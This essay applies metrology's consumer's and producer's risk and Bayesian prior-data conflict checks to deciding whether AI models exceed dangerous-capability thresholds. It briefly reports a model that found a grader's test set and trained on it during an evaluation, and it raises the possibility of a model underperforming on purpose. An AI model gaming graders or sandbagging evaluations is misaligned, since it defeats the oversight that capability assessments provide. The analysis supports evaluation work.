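The rule can err by passing a model above the threshold or by holding back one below it. Metrologists call the probability of the first error the consumer's risk and the probability of the second the producer's risk. OIML explains that the buyer often pays for a faulty item that passes inspection, while the manufacturer loses the sale of a good item that fails. Most of the harm from wrongly passing an AI model falls on the public. Wrongly holding one back harms the developer, which delays a release or adds safeguards that the model didn't need.

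OIML also calls a wrong pass a "false positive", because the inspector is testing for conformity. Someone testing for a dangerous capability would probably call the same error a false negative.

### Four risks

Each of the two risks has a specific version, for one model with a known score, and a global version, for a model nobody has evaluated yet.

The specific consumer's risk is the probability that a given model that passed is above the threshold. With a prior mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6, this risk is 6% for a score of 57 and 18% for a score of 60, the highest passing score. The specific producer's risk is the probability that a given model that failed is below the threshold. Under the same prior, a model that scores 62 fails but has a 69% chance of being below the threshold, because the prior lowers the estimate of its capability to 58.3.

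The global risks combine two events:

global consumer's risk = P(true capability above the threshold *and* score at or below the pass mark)

global producer's risk = P(true capability at or below the threshold *and* score above the pass mark)

To calculate the first, the assessor goes through every capability above 60, multiplies its prior probability by the chance that such a model would pass, and adds up the results:

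global consumer's risk = ∫ prior(t) × P(score ≤ pass mark, given t) dt, for t from 60 upwards

With an uncertainty of 4 points, a model at 62 has a 31% chance of scoring 60 or less, a model at 65 has an 11% chance, and a model at 70 has a 0.6% chance. Weighted by the prior, these chances add up to a global consumer's risk of 1.4%. The corresponding global producer's risk is 4.9%.

### Resistors and AI models, counted

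OIML illustrates the global risks with a factory that makes 1,500-ohm resistors. Each resistor must be within 0.2 ohms of that value, but the machine's output varies with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% of the resistors are out of tolerance. A better machine would cost too much, so the factory inspects the resistors instead. Its meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and it accepts only resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of the target.

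Of 100 resistors, 90 are good and 10 are bad (out of tolerance). The inspection accepts 83 of the good ones and one of the bad ones, so only about 1% of the accepted resistors are bad. It rejects the other 16, of which 7 (44%) are good. The factory scraps these 7 good resistors, but the inspection cuts the share of bad ones from 10% to about 1%.

The same kind of count for 1,000 imaginary AI models, with the prior centred on 50 and a pass mark of 60, gives:

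| | Score 60 or less (pass) | Score above 60 (held back) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Below the threshold | 903 | 49 | 952 |
| Total | 917 | 83 | 1,000 |

Of the 83 models held back, 49 are below the threshold. A lower pass mark would protect the public better but hold back more models that are below the threshold. A pass mark of 56.5 limits the specific consumer's risk to 5% under this prior. It lowers the global consumer's risk from 1.4% to 0.4% but raises the global producer's risk from 4.9% to 14%.

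A more accurate evaluation reduces both risks. If the developer halved the uncertainty to 2 points and kept the pass mark at 60, the consumer's risk would fall to 0.9% and the producer's risk to 1.9%. The developer gains more from this than the public does, so it has its own reason to pay for better evaluations.

### Three percentages from the same 14 models

The 14 wrong passes are 1.4% of all the models, 1.5% of the models that passed, and about 30% of the models that are truly above the threshold. So a developer who says the rule wrongly passes only 1.4% of models and a critic who says it misses almost a third of the dangerous ones would both be correct.

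OIML's formula for the global consumer's risk gives the probability that an item is bad *and* passes, which is 1.4% here. But the guide defines this risk as the "probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted", which most readers would take to mean the share of bad items that pass, or 30%. Elsewhere the guide correctly describes it as the chance that an item picked at random from the production process will be falsely accepted.

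The guide seems to make a mistake in another example, about ball bearings. About 4.2% of the bearings exceed a limit on unwanted sideways motion, and the manufacturer sets its pass mark so that the global consumer's risk is 0.1%. The global producer's risk is then 7.5%. OIML takes this to mean that about 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection are good. By its formula, though, 75 of every 1,000 bearings produced are good but fail. Another 41 or so are bad and fail, so good bearings make up about 65% of the failures, not 7.5%.

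*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) lists three definitions of the consumer's risk that engineers have used to plan tests of products such as parachutes and engines. The classical risk is the chance that a product with one particular unacceptable reliability passes. The average risk is the chance that a product passes given that its reliability is anywhere in the unacceptable range. The posterior risk is the chance that a product is unacceptable given that it has passed. In the AI example, the classical risk is 11% (taking a true capability of 65 as the unacceptable level), the average risk is 30% and the posterior risk is 1.5%.

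The classical figure has the advantage of needing no prior. A developer and a regulator who disagree about what to expect from a new model can still agree that a model at 65 would be wrongly accepted 11% of the time, if they agree on the evaluation's error. Göb and colleagues point out that ISO 3534-2, a standard on statistical vocabulary, defines the consumer's risk this way, while the metrologists start from the measured value. NASA's measurement handbook treats "unconditional" and "conditional" false accept risk as separate quantities. An AI developer that publishes an error rate should say what it is a percentage of.

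### Why the average looks so low

A global consumer's risk of 1.4% may seem hard to reconcile with specific risks of 6% and 18%. But the global risk is made up of specific risks. Let r(s) be the specific risk at score s, and let h(s) be the probability density of that score before the evaluation. The probability of scoring s and being above the threshold is then r(s) × h(s). Göb and colleagues write the global consumer's risk as the sum of these products over all passing scores:

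global consumer's risk = ∫ r(s) × h(s) ds, for s up to the pass mark

The pass rate is the same integral without r(s). Dividing the global consumer's risk by the pass rate therefore gives the average specific risk r(s) among the models that pass, with each passing score weighted by how often it occurs. In the example, 1.42% divided by 91.7% is 1.55%.

Before the evaluation, the assessor expects a score of 50, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points (the square root of 36 + 16). Splitting the passing models by score shows where the wrong passes come from:

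| Score | Models out of 1,000 | Truly above the threshold | Average specific risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 50 to 55 | 256 | 2.1 | 0.8% |
| 55 to 60 | 161 | 12.0 | 7.5% |
| All that pass | 917 | 14.2 | 1.5% |

More than half of the passing models score below 50 and carry almost no risk, which pulls the average down. About 85% of the wrong passes come from the 161 models that score between 55 and 60. A developer whose model scored 59 can't cite the average of 1.5% in its defence, because the assessor knows the score, and the average includes hundreds of models with much lower scores.

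### The same test with a more capable field

The global risk depends on the models as well as on the test. OIML notes that if a factory rarely makes items near the limit, an inspector has fewer chances to make a mistake. AI developers are in the opposite position because each generation of models tends to start closer to the threshold than the last. In the next table, only the prior mean changes, while the evaluation and the pass mark of 60 stay the same.

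| Prior mean | Above the threshold before the evaluation | Pass rate | Global consumer's risk | Share of passing models above the threshold | Share of models above the threshold that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 54 | 16% | 80% | 4.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 58 | 37% | 61% | 7.9% | 13% | 21% |
| 62 | 63% | 39% | 10.0% | 26% | 16% |

When the prior mean rises from 50 to 58, the global consumer's risk grows more than fivefold, to about 8%, even though the test is the same. An error rate that a developer calculated for one generation of models can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

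The last column moves the other way. As the field advances, the rule catches a larger share of the dangerous models, because more of them are far above 60 and easy to recognise. But the number of wrong passes still rises, because there are so many more dangerous models. A regulator who tracked only the last column would wrongly conclude that the rule was getting safer.

With a prior mean of 58, the regulator would have to lower the pass mark to about 55.5 to bring the global consumer's risk back to 1.4%, and only 36% of models would then pass. Even so, about 4% of the models that passed would be above the threshold, compared with 1.5% originally. The global risk is the same only because so few models pass, and it would be zero if none passed.

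### Does a global risk mean anything for AI models?

Traditionally, a global risk is a frequency. A factory measures a large batch of items, passes some, checks those later with a much more accurate instrument and counts the bad ones. OIML therefore describes average risk in terms of "nominally identical" items. Frontier AI models don't fit this description, because there are only a few dozen of them, they differ in size, design and training, and no existing instrument could later establish their true capability.

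Even for factories, it can be hard to say which items belong together. In the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, a technical report on testing materials with several components, Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020) caution that past test results may be a poor basis for a prior if the producer's raw materials changed while the results were being collected. AI developers change their equivalent of raw materials with almost every release, so the problem of choosing a reference class arises again.

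OIML, by contrast, calculates global risks from probability distributions and sees no need "to consider an ensemble of measured items that may not, in fact, exist". On this view, 1.4% is the probability, given the prior, that a single model nobody has evaluated yet will be above the threshold and pass anyway.

Global risks can also be added up across models that have nothing in common. Suppose regulators apply the rule to 30 models, ten with a prior mean of 50, ten with 54 and ten with 58. The expected number of wrong passes is the sum of the 30 global risks, about 1.3. This holds even if the models' errors are related, for example because every evaluator uses the same weak tools, although related errors would make it more likely that several models wrongly pass at once.

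Results from 30 models cannot show whether the calculation was right. The calculated probabilities will agree, on average, with measured frequencies only if the prior and the likelihood are correct, although OIML says they always will. If both are correct and the errors are independent, there is a 25% chance of no wrong passes among the 30 models and a 15% chance of three or more. If every risk were twice as high as calculated, there would still be a 6% chance of none. Regulators also might never learn of a wrong pass, because someone would first have to discover the missed capability.

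The global risk of a frontier model therefore makes sense as a forecast of errors, but hardly as a record of past ones. The case for using it is strongest when regulators compare rules before any model has been evaluated, because they then need only a rough idea of how many errors each rule would produce.

### Choosing a rule and judging a model

Once a model has a score, the specific risk is the right figure for deciding what to do with the model. The global risk does not depend on that score, so using it would discard the result of the evaluation.

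The sources disagree about how to design a rule. Göb and colleagues argue for using the classical risks, because producers and consumers usually know which quality levels they find unacceptable and can limit the chance of passing them, typically to 5% or 10%. They think it makes no sense to design an inspection plan around particular measured values. OIML, by contrast, treats setting a pass mark that guarantees a minimum conformance probability for each item as one of its two main problems. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability*, which Göb co-wrote with Uhlig, Colson and colleagues, also bases its rules on the conformance probability.

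For dangerous capabilities, there is a good reason to side with OIML, because a limit on the global risk can be too easy to meet. With the prior centred on 50, only 4.8% of models are above the threshold, so a rule that limited the global consumer's risk to 5% could pass every model without testing any. A 5% limit on the specific risk requires a pass mark of 56.5, which lowers the average risk among passing models to about 0.5%. The public is also exposed to each released model, and a very safe model does not reduce the danger from one that scored just under the pass mark.

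The global figures are still useful for checking what such a rule would cost. A regulator could set the pass mark from the specific risk, then use the global producer's risk to see how many harmless models it would hold back, and the classical risk to see how often a model well above the threshold would slip through. (Limits on long-run errors can also restrain an assessor who might otherwise choose a convenient prior.)

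Planning a test and judging its result can call for different priors. Wilson and Farrow recommend that a manufacturer use its own beliefs to estimate a product's chance of passing, which they call assurance, while the analysis of the result uses a more conservative prior or the consumer's. Suppose a developer expects its model to be at about 50, but the regulator judges it with the prior centred on 62 and a 5% limit. The pass mark is then 51.2, and under the developer's prior the model has a 57% chance of passing. If the regulator shared that prior, the chance would be 82%. The developer can use this estimate when deciding how much to spend on the evaluation.

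The two sides may also have different prior information. *Risk calculations for conformity assessment in practice* (2019), by researchers at the French, British and Swedish metrology institutes, notes that a testing laboratory may have trouble getting prior information that the manufacturer has from running the production process. Outside evaluators of AI models have the same trouble finding out how much compute a developer used to train a model.

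### Several thresholds at once

Developers usually set separate thresholds for several dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that passes all of them may still exceed any one. Kuselman and colleagues study this problem for chemical products. If the remaining uncertainties are independent, the probability that an item which passed every test violates at least one limit is:

total specific consumer's risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

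With a specific risk of 5% for each threshold, the total risk is 10% for two thresholds, 14% for three and 19% for four. To keep the total at 5%, a developer with four thresholds would have to keep each risk to about 1.3%. With a flat prior and an uncertainty of 4 points, that would lower each pass mark from 53.4 to 51.1.

One example comes from customs control. Industrial alcohol is exempt from the tax on drinking alcohol, so EU rules require producers to make it undrinkable by adding minimum amounts of three substances. A batch tests slightly above the minimum for all three and passes. The risk that it actually contains too little is 1.4% for the first substance, 4.5% for the second and 13.8% for the third, so the total risk that at least one is below its minimum is 19%. If the customs laboratory considers only the first two, the total risk drops to 6% for the same batch. Similarly, an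 AI developer that assesses fewer dangers will report a lower total risk.

Global risks combine differently, because an item has to pass every test before anyone can wrongly accept it. Suppose the tests are independent, and each has a pass rate of 90% and a global consumer's risk of 5%. The total global risk is then 8.8% for two tests, 11.5% for three and 13.4% for four. Kuselman and colleagues conclude from such figures that the risk grows with the number of components. With more tests, however, the risk peaks at about 16% for eight and falls to 8% for twenty, because few items pass that many. Of those that pass all twenty, 68% violate at least one limit. This is another reason to look at the share of passing models that are above a threshold, not just the global risk.

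A model is less likely to be held wrongly when it fails more than one test. A model that scores 62 on one test has a 69% chance of being below that test's threshold. If it scores 62 on two independent tests, the chance that it is below both thresholds, and so should have passed, is 48%.

Assuming independence can change the calculated risk, though not always by much. Kuselman and colleagues analysed 105 lots of a cold and flu tablet with four active ingredients, each of which must be within 5% of the labelled amount. The total global consumer's risk was 0.19% whether they ignored the correlations between ingredients or used the observed ones, the largest of which was 0.54. With every correlation at 0.7, the risk fell to 0.10%. They found the effect of correlation on the specific risks hard to predict.

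Errors in different tests of an AI model are probably related, since the same poor tools or prompts can lower its scores in both cybersecurity and biology. Four risks of 5% would then give a combined risk below the 19% for independent errors, but no lower than 5%, the risk from any one threshold. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the combined risk could be anywhere between 5% and 20%. A developer that can't estimate the correlations could publish that range.

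## Detecting a new model that contradicts its prior

The risk figures for a rule and the exceedance probability for a single model both depend on a prior, which may be wrong about the new model. The model's evaluation score provides some evidence of whether it is, because the prior implies which scores are likely. When a model gets a score that was very improbable under the prior, statisticians call it a prior-data conflict.

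With normal distributions, the expected score is the prior mean, and the variances of the prior and the evaluation add up:

predictive variance = u₀² + u²

For the prior centred on 50, this gives the standard deviation of 7.2 points already used for the global risks. OIML lists this distribution of scores in an annex on normal distributions. An assessor who believes this prior should expect 95% of scores to fall between about 36 and 64.

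Suppose the new model scores 66 instead of 57. That is 16 points, or 2.2 predictive standard deviations, above the expected score of 50. If the prior is right, the probability of a score at least this far from 50, in either direction, is only about 2.7%. The score is therefore evidence against the prior, but the prior still lowers the exceedance probability to 63%, from 93% under a flat prior.

### Box's predictive check

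The statistician George Box proposed checks of this kind in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) and defended them in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982). He distinguished estimation, in which a scientist works out what the data imply given the prior and likelihood, from criticism, in which the scientist asks whether such data could plausibly have arisen if both were right. Bayes' theorem handles estimation, but the posterior can't show that the prior or likelihood was wrong, because its calculation assumes both.

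Box's check adds up the prior probabilities of every outcome that was no more likely than the one observed. In his example, the prior for a success rate is Beta(4,16), which has a mean of 20%, and there are ten trials. Eight successes give 0.13%, which calls the prior into question. Three successes give 49%, which doesn't. (Box prints 42%, but his formula gives 49%.)

A new model's score can be checked against its prior by computing the total probability that the prior gave to scores no more likely than the observed one. A small total suggests a conflict. For example, a model with a Beta(3,7) prior on its success rate is evaluated on 20 tasks. If it solves 8, the total is 47%, which is no sign of conflict. If it solves 15, the total is 1.2%, which suggests that the score conflicts with the prior.

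With normal distributions, the posterior gives no warning of a conflict, because its uncertainty is the same however much the prior and the score disagree:

| Score | Distance from the expected score, in predictive standard deviations | Two-sided probability | Posterior mean | Posterior uncertainty | Exceedance probability | With a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1.0 | 33% | 54.8 | 3.3 | 6% | 23% |
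| 66 | 2.2 | 2.7% | 61.1 | 3.3 | 63% | 93% |
| 90 | 5.5 | 0.000003% | 77.7 | 3.3 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

After a score of 90, the posterior puts the true capability between 71 and 84 with 95% probability. The middle of that range, 77.7, fits neither the prior nor the score, since it is 4.6 standard deviations above the prior mean and about three standard errors below the score. At least one of the two must be wrong, but the formula averages them, and the posterior standard deviation is still the usual 3.3 points.

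A narrow prior is more dangerous. If the prior centred on 50 had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 6, a score of 66 would give an exceedance probability of 0.007%. The model would pass under even a 0.1% limit, although it scored six points above the threshold. The predictive check would catch the problem, because it gives 0.03%. Box points out that as the prior becomes narrower, the posterior approaches the prior whatever the data. In that limit, his check becomes an ordinary significance test of the prior mean.

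### Separating a bad prior from a bad likelihood

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, point out that earlier checks, including Box's, tested the prior and the likelihood together. They recommend checking the likelihood first, because comparing the score with the prior is pointless if the likelihood is wrong. Separating the two checks also matters because enough data will eventually outweigh a bad prior but won't fix a bad likelihood.

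Evans and Moshonov also limit the data an assessor should use to check the prior, which for 20 independent tasks is the number solved. They prove that once this number is known, the other details of the results have the same distribution under every prior. Those details therefore can't be evidence against any prior, but they can be evidence against the likelihood.

Suppose evaluators run the 20 tasks in random order, and the model solves the first eight and fails the last twelve. Eight successes out of 20 fit the Beta(3,7) prior well. But if the tasks are independent, the chance that all eight successes come first is about 1 in 126,000. Something probably went wrong partway through, such as the agent running out of its computing budget.

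Some Bayesians think that a prior doesn't need to be checked for conflict with the data if it honestly states the assessor's beliefs. Evans and Moshonov reply that it is still useful to know whether a conflict exists, especially when other people will rely on the analysis. This applies to most assessments of capability thresholds, since regulators and the public rely on them but did not choose the prior.

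### What the check misses

The check can miss a prior that is badly wrong. The prior centred on 50 is based on four predecessors but doesn't account for their steady improvement. If the new model's capability actually comes from a distribution centred on 60, with the same spread, a check that raises an alarm below 5% will do so only about 28% of the time. The check also can't settle which of the two priors in the running example is better. A score of 57 gives 33% with the prior centred on 50 and 49% with the one centred on 62, so it contradicts neither.

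False alarms are also common. A regulator who checked 30 independent evaluations at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of at least one alarm even if every prior were correct.

An assessor can avoid alarms altogether by choosing a vague prior. With a uniform prior on the success rate, every number of solved tasks is equally probable, so the check always gives 100%. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence for a prior unless its prediction was reasonably precise.

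### When a conflict changes the result

Evans and Moshonov distinguish between detecting a conflict and showing that it matters. They suggest repeating the analysis with a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the results hardly differ. For a score of 66, the two results differ by 30 percentage points. But if the developer passes only models with an exceedance probability of 5% or less, the model fails with either prior. The difference would matter to someone who used the probability itself, for example to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

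A more precise evaluation makes a conflict with the prior easier to detect, but the conflict affects the result less. If the evaluation were accurate to 1 point, a score of 66 would give 0.9% on the predictive check, a stronger sign of conflict than before. But the probability that the model exceeds the threshold would be almost 100% with or without the prior.

For pass/fail tests, Evans and Moshonov give a formula for how far a Beta prior can move the most probable success rate. With the Beta(3,7) prior and 20 tasks, the limit is 29 percentage points. To guarantee a shift of no more than 5 points, the evaluation would need 152 tasks.

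The details of the prior also matter more when it conflicts with the data. Evans and Englert note that Bayesian results can be expected to be robust to the prior only when the two agree. If the assessor widens the prior's standard deviation from 5 points to 7, the posterior mean rises by 1.0 point after a score of 57, but by 2.3 points after a score of 66. After the score of 66, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold rises from 47% to 72%.

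### Finding the cause of a surprisingly high score

A score of 66 could be luck, but there are at least four other explanations. The new model may be much more capable than its predecessors. Test items may have leaked into its training data. The evaluators may have changed the test set-up. Or the assessor may have built the prior from the wrong reference class.

Whether to trust the score or the prior depends on why they disagree. If the model's capability really jumped, or the reference class was wrong, the score is sound and the probability that the model exceeds the threshold should be close to the 93% from the flat prior. If the test items leaked, the score may be very weak evidence, and the probability should move back towards the prior's 5%. The 63% figure is a compromise that fits neither case, so the assessor should look for the cause of the disagreement before using it.

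To test for leaks, evaluators can compare the model's results on old, public tasks with its results on new, unpublished ones. A leak should raise only the old results. Evaluators also need to read records of what the model did during the test, because it can obtain answers then that it never saw in training. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes a forecasting task in which the model found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores.

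A changed set-up is easier to detect. The evaluators can rerun the previous model with the new tools and budget, and if its score rises by a similar amount, the set-up caused the increase.

If neither a leak nor the set-up explains the score, the remaining explanations are a real jump in capability and a wrong reference class. The score is sound in both cases, so the distinction matters less for the current verdict than for the next model's prior. If the model is surprising because it is larger than its predecessors, other models of that size should also score above the old trend, while smaller ones should stay on it. After a general jump, smaller models should improve too. The same question arose with GPT-6 Astra, which scored well above what the gains between OpenAI's earlier releases suggested.

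An assessor could give each explanation a prior probability and use Bayes' theorem to compare them. Box objects that this works only if the list of explanations is complete. In his example, three explanations receive probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. But if a fourth explanation that nobody has thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three together, the third explanation's true probability is only about 0.1%. He thinks a predictive check could show that the third explanation doesn't fit the data and provide clues to what is missing.

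### Scores far below the prior

The check is two-sided because a very low score also needs an explanation. With the prior centred on 62, a score of 46 is just as surprising as a score of 66 was with the prior centred on 50. The evaluation lowers the probability that the model exceeds the threshold from 63% to 0.3%, so the model passes easily.

But a score this low may mean that the evaluation failed to draw out the model's ability. The tools may have been broken, or the model may have refused some tasks or underperformed on purpose. Suppose that after an investigation, the assessor still thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluation failed completely and the score is uninformative. If it did fail, the exceedance probability is the prior's 63%. The weighted average of the two possibilities is 6.6%, almost all of it from the chance of a failed evaluation, which is too high for a 5% limit.

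Anthropic found one such failure, a bug in its test software that limited models to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) of context even if they could handle a million. It reran the tests for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and updated the scores, but its earlier conclusions did not change. In an external test of Mythos Preview's research ability, the model had too little time to run many experiments, so the card treats the results as a lower bound.

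Evaluators tend to investigate results that look wrong, and a developer hoping to release a model may find a low score easier to accept than a high one. A rule that required an investigation whenever the predictive check fell below 5%, whether the score was unexpectedly high or unexpectedly low, would reduce this bias.

### Breaks in AI trends

Conflicts between new models and earlier trends are not rare. A surprising benchmark result can come from a change in capability or from the way the benchmark turns capability into a score.

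The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. For a prior based on this trend, the change raises the expected growth in task length from 2.8 times a year to 5.9 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends.

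Much of this break probably reflects a change in capability. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which holds recent models back more than older ones, so the results should understate the improvement. The 4.7-month estimate also stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. In a different kind of test, where models attack small simulated company networks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10.

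The size of the break is much less certain. Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. An assessor can therefore say that both models were above the trend, but not by how much. AISI doesn't know whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

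The scale matters more for ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and within six months GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Models of quite different ability get nearly the same score at the very bottom of the scale, so capability could have been rising steadily for a long time before scores rose noticeably. A prior built from that first score should therefore have been very wide.

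The set-up also has a large effect on this test. On the day of Astra's launch, the foundation reported a score of 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing long contexts. The 62.7% comes from the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. The increase from 0.5% therefore looks like real progress on this kind of task, but it was probably less sudden than the percentages make it seem.

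Human forecasts can also conflict with a score. On one coding benchmark, the median expert forecast was 14% and the actual score was 33%. This 19-point error is large, since the best method in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues had a typical error of 8.2 points. But it doesn't show a break in capability, because a trend fitted to earlier scores might have predicted 33%. Measuring in percentage points also makes the error look bigger. The odds of solving a task were three times what the experts expected, which a moderate gain in ability can produce on the steep part of an S-shaped curve relating ability to score.

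Breaks may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. An assessor whose threshold concerns such tasks shouldn't raise the prior just because mathematics and programming scores have jumped.

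### Trend tests in system cards

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began testing its models against its own past trend. It compares the slopes of earlier and later trend lines using its internal version of Epoch AI's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It fits these lines only to its models that advanced the company's own frontier.

A ratio of slopes can show that the trend bent upwards, but not how improbable the new score was. In a test closer to Box's check, Anthropic also recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is sensible because a prior that already includes the new model's score can't be tested against that score.

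In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the fitted line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it, according to a reader comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. To judge whether 5.8 points is surprising, an assessor also needs to know the score's uncertainty. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave that model a score of 162.0 with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, which implies a standard uncertainty of nearly 3 points. If Mythos Preview's score was about as uncertain, it was roughly two predictive standard deviations above the line. A deviation at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 5% if the trend still holds, which is a reason to investigate but not strong evidence of a break in the trend.

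*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers two possible reasons that Mythos Preview contradicted its prior: it may belong to a larger class of model than its predecessors, and Anthropic's internal benchmarks may inflate its score. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi favours size as the explanation, because Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the line. In Bayesian terms, this would mean that the reference class was wrong and that an assessor should use separate priors for the two sizes of model.

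The choice of benchmarks probably matters too. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index. If the same model breaks the trend on one index and fits it on another, the difference must come at least partly from how the indices are built. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, and few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

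Anthropic also had to decide what caused the bend, because one of its capability thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It interviewed the staff involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It shared more details with external reviewers but not with the public. The cause also affects the next prior, because a single research advance would raise the line once without changing its slope, whereas AI that speeds up research would make the line steeper.

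Mythos 5.1 was above Anthropic's historical trend but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not see it as a sign of further acceleration. That seems reasonable, but the same score can then contradict a prior based on the older trend and agree with one based on the newer trend. A developer that refits its trend after every surprising result will rarely detect another. It could avoid this by also reporting how far each new model is from a trend line fixed in advance.

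## Priors that give way when the data disagree

When a predictive check finds a conflict, the assessor could drop the informed prior and use a flat one. Medical statisticians do something similar with data from older trials. They test whether the old and new data agree, then pool the two completely or not at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *PPD-CPP* that this all-or-nothing approach can lose statistical power and produce too many false positives.

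Switching to a flat prior when the score fails a check for conflict with the original prior also makes the result jump. Suppose the original prior is centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 6, and the check is at the 5% level. A score of 64.1 just passes, and the exceedance probability is 47%. A score of 64.2 fails, so the assessor switches to the flat prior and the probability becomes 85%. A prior that loses influence gradually as the conflict grows avoids this jump.

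### Mixing an informed prior with a broad one

In *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (2014), Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues build such a prior, called a robust mixture prior, by adding a weakly informative component to a prior based on older trials. For the AI model, the assessor could put 80% of the weight on the informed prior and 20% on a broad one, also centred on 50 but with a standard deviation of 20.

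After the evaluation, each component's weight changes according to how well it predicted the score:

new weight of broad part = w_b × m_b ÷ (w_b × m_b + w_i × m_i)

Here w_b and w_i are the starting weights of the broad and informed parts, and m_b and m_i are the probability densities of the observed score under each part. The densities come from the predictive distributions, whose standard deviations are √(400 + 16) ≈ 20.4 points for the broad part and 7.2 points for the informed part, as before.

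Suppose the model scores 66. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The informed part gave this score a density of 0.0047 and the broad part 0.0144, about three times as much.
2. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.8 × 0.0047 = 0.0038 and 0.2 × 0.0144 = 0.0029. The broad part's share of the total is 43%, up from 20%.
3. The exceedance probability is 62.7% under the informed part and 91.5% under the broad part. Weighting them by 57% and 43% gives 75%.

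| Score | Final weight of the broad part | Informed prior alone | Mixture | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 12% | 6% | 8% | 23% |
| 62 | 23% | 31% | 38% | 69% |
| 66 | 43% | 63% | 75% | 93% |
| 70 | 72% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

At a score of 57, the informed part predicted the score better than the broad part, so the mixture stays close to the informed prior. The two parts have equal weight at a score of about 67. The mixture's result does not jump around the 5% cutoff of the predictive check; it is 58% for a score of 64.1 and 59% for 64.2.

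The same method works for counts of solved tasks. Suppose the prior is a mixture with 80% of its weight on Beta(3,7) and 20% on the uniform prior. A model that solves 8 of 20 tasks then has an 8% probability of exceeding a 50% success rate, compared with 7% under Beta(3,7) alone. If it solves 15, the probability is 95% under the mixture, compared with 87% under Beta(3,7) alone.

Mixtures help most when the informed prior is far too narrow. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 6, the informed prior alone outweighs the data so heavily that a model could score 85 and still pass under a 5% limit. Adding the broad part lowers the highest passing score to 57.8.

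As a side effect, the posterior can have two peaks. If the narrow prior is part of the mixture and the model scores 62, the peaks are near 52 and 62, and the average of 58 lies in the dip between them. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) treats strong double peaks as a sign of an unresolved conflict. The exceedance probability, about 41% here, is still valid, but an assessor who reported only the average would hide the disagreement between the prior and the data.

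### Heavy-tailed priors

A single prior can also give way if it has heavy tails, meaning that its density falls off slowly far from the centre. The usual choice is Student's t-distribution. A prior's pull on the estimate is roughly the evaluation's variance multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of the prior's density. At a distance d from the centre, the steepness of that slope is:

normal prior: d / u₀²

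t prior: (ν + 1) × d / (ντ² + d²)

The t-distribution's width is τ, and ν is its number of degrees of freedom. A lower ν means heavier tails. The normal prior's slope keeps getting steeper with distance, but the t prior's becomes shallower again once d² exceeds ντ². The table shows how many points each prior, centred on 50, moves the estimate below the score:

| Score | Normal, standard deviation 6 | 80/20 mixture | Student's t, ν = 3, τ = 6 |
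|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 90 | 12.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 18.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

For scores of 57 and 66, the t prior gives probabilities of 8% and 78% that the model exceeds the threshold, much like the mixture prior. The two priors differ only at extreme scores. There, the mixture's informed component has lost its weight, but its broad component is a normal distribution, so it pulls the estimate toward its mean more strongly as scores become more extreme.

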